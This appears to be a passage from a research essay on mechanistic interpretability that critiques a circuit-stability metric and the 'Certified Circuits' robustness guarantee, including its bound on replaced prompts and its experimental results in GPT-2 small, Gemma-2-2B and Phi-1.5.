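A model that uses the same circuit for every version of a task might be expected to generalise better than one that uses a different circuit for each. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, makes this idea measurable. For each subtask $s$, Sun estimates how much ablating each connection would change the model's performance, which gives a list of importances $c_s$. The stability of the circuit is the average similarity between subtasks,

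$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. It is 1 if the connections have the same order of importance in every subtask.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition, divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Grouping subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five groups. Sums with the longer number first fell in a different group from sums with the longer number second. A model that treats $a + b$ and $b + a$ alike should use the same circuit for both, but Gemma's accuracy on such mirrored subtasks sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points.

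The instability and the errors therefore occurred together, but Sun measured them on the same 64 subtasks. A real forecast would require measuring stability on, for example, sums of up to four digits and then predicting accuracy on longer ones. The number of groups also depends on the cut-off. There is one group at 0.4, and most of the separate groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79, although a plot without a cut-off shows similar clusters.

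A second experiment shows that low stability can be good or bad. Phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions with and without brackets. If "not" is the only operator, brackets don't affect the answer, but the model used different circuits, and adding brackets reduced its performance by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so Sun would want the model to use different circuits. It did, and its performance was stable. A researcher can therefore tell whether a difference between circuits is a warning only if they already know how the task should work.

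Sun also found that stability and accuracy rose when two larger models reasoned step by step about statements on sport. The subtasks in that experiment were random fifths of one dataset, so the stability score mainly reflected how much the circuit varied from sample to sample.

*Certified Circuits* offers a mathematical guarantee against that kind of variation. It works with any method of searching for circuits:

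1. Delete each prompt in the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Search for a circuit using the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component is in the circuit.
4. Keep the components that are in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits.

Suppose someone replaces $r$ of the original prompts. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of the replacements, and the search runs on exactly the data it could have had before. The replacements can therefore lower a component's share by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ still has a majority if

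$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With the paper's default settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the limit is one prompt. The largest limit it mentions is 59, which at the same $\tau$ would require $p$ to be about 0.99, leaving an average of two prompts per search from a dataset of 200. The paper describes the certified circuit as unchanged within the limit, but the formula only guarantees that each kept component would still be in more than half of the circuits, which might not be enough to clear $\tau$ again.

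The guarantee covers which components the search selects, not how the circuit behaves or what happens on a new template. If a dataset has 200 sentences that all mention the receiver first, switching to sentences that mention the giver first takes 200 edits, far beyond the limit. If the model uses a shortcut on all 200 original sentences, almost every search could find the shortcut's components, and the method would certify them. Heuristics might then pass as often as general mechanisms do, which would make the likelihood ratio close to 1.

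The evidence that certified circuits do better on new prompts is experimental. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit got 91% right on shifted prompts for a harder version of the indirect object task, and an ordinary circuit got 85%. Both got everything right on the greater-than task, but the certified circuit needed 80% fewer connections. But the full model got only 79% on the harder indirect object task, so a circuit that gets 91% isn't reproducing what the model does. The paper also reports each circuit at its most accurate size and uses the best certification settings for each language task, which makes the scores look better than if the researchers had fixed these choices in advance.

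### Will the mechanism survive?

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow, Huang and colleagues predicted which answers would be correct, and the AIMO entrants predict which answers will survive changes to the problem. Sun compared stability with accuracy. None of them predicted which published descriptions of mechanisms would still be correct on new inputs.

Success at one kind of prediction doesn't guarantee success at the other. GPT-2 small usually picks the right name even on sentences where the three-step description of its mechanism fails. In the bracket models, an attention head could help predict the nesting rule while working against it.

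Li and colleagues collected some data on whether a head's description holds on new strings. Of the heads that tracked violations on familiar strings, 77% also did so on new ones. No head that consistently favoured violations on familiar strings switched to favouring other positions. Among the heads whose preference depended on how the string ended, 25% changed to consistently favouring violations on the new strings, although their description predicted the opposite. A head's type on familiar strings therefore gave some indication of whether its description would hold. But these figures cover only where the heads attend, in models with at most 153,000 parameters.

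A direct study of published mechanisms would need many of them. Suppose researchers score 20 mechanisms on a test, and new inputs later show that ten are general and ten are heuristics. If nine of the general ones and six of the heuristics had passed, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.6, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the test was uninformative.
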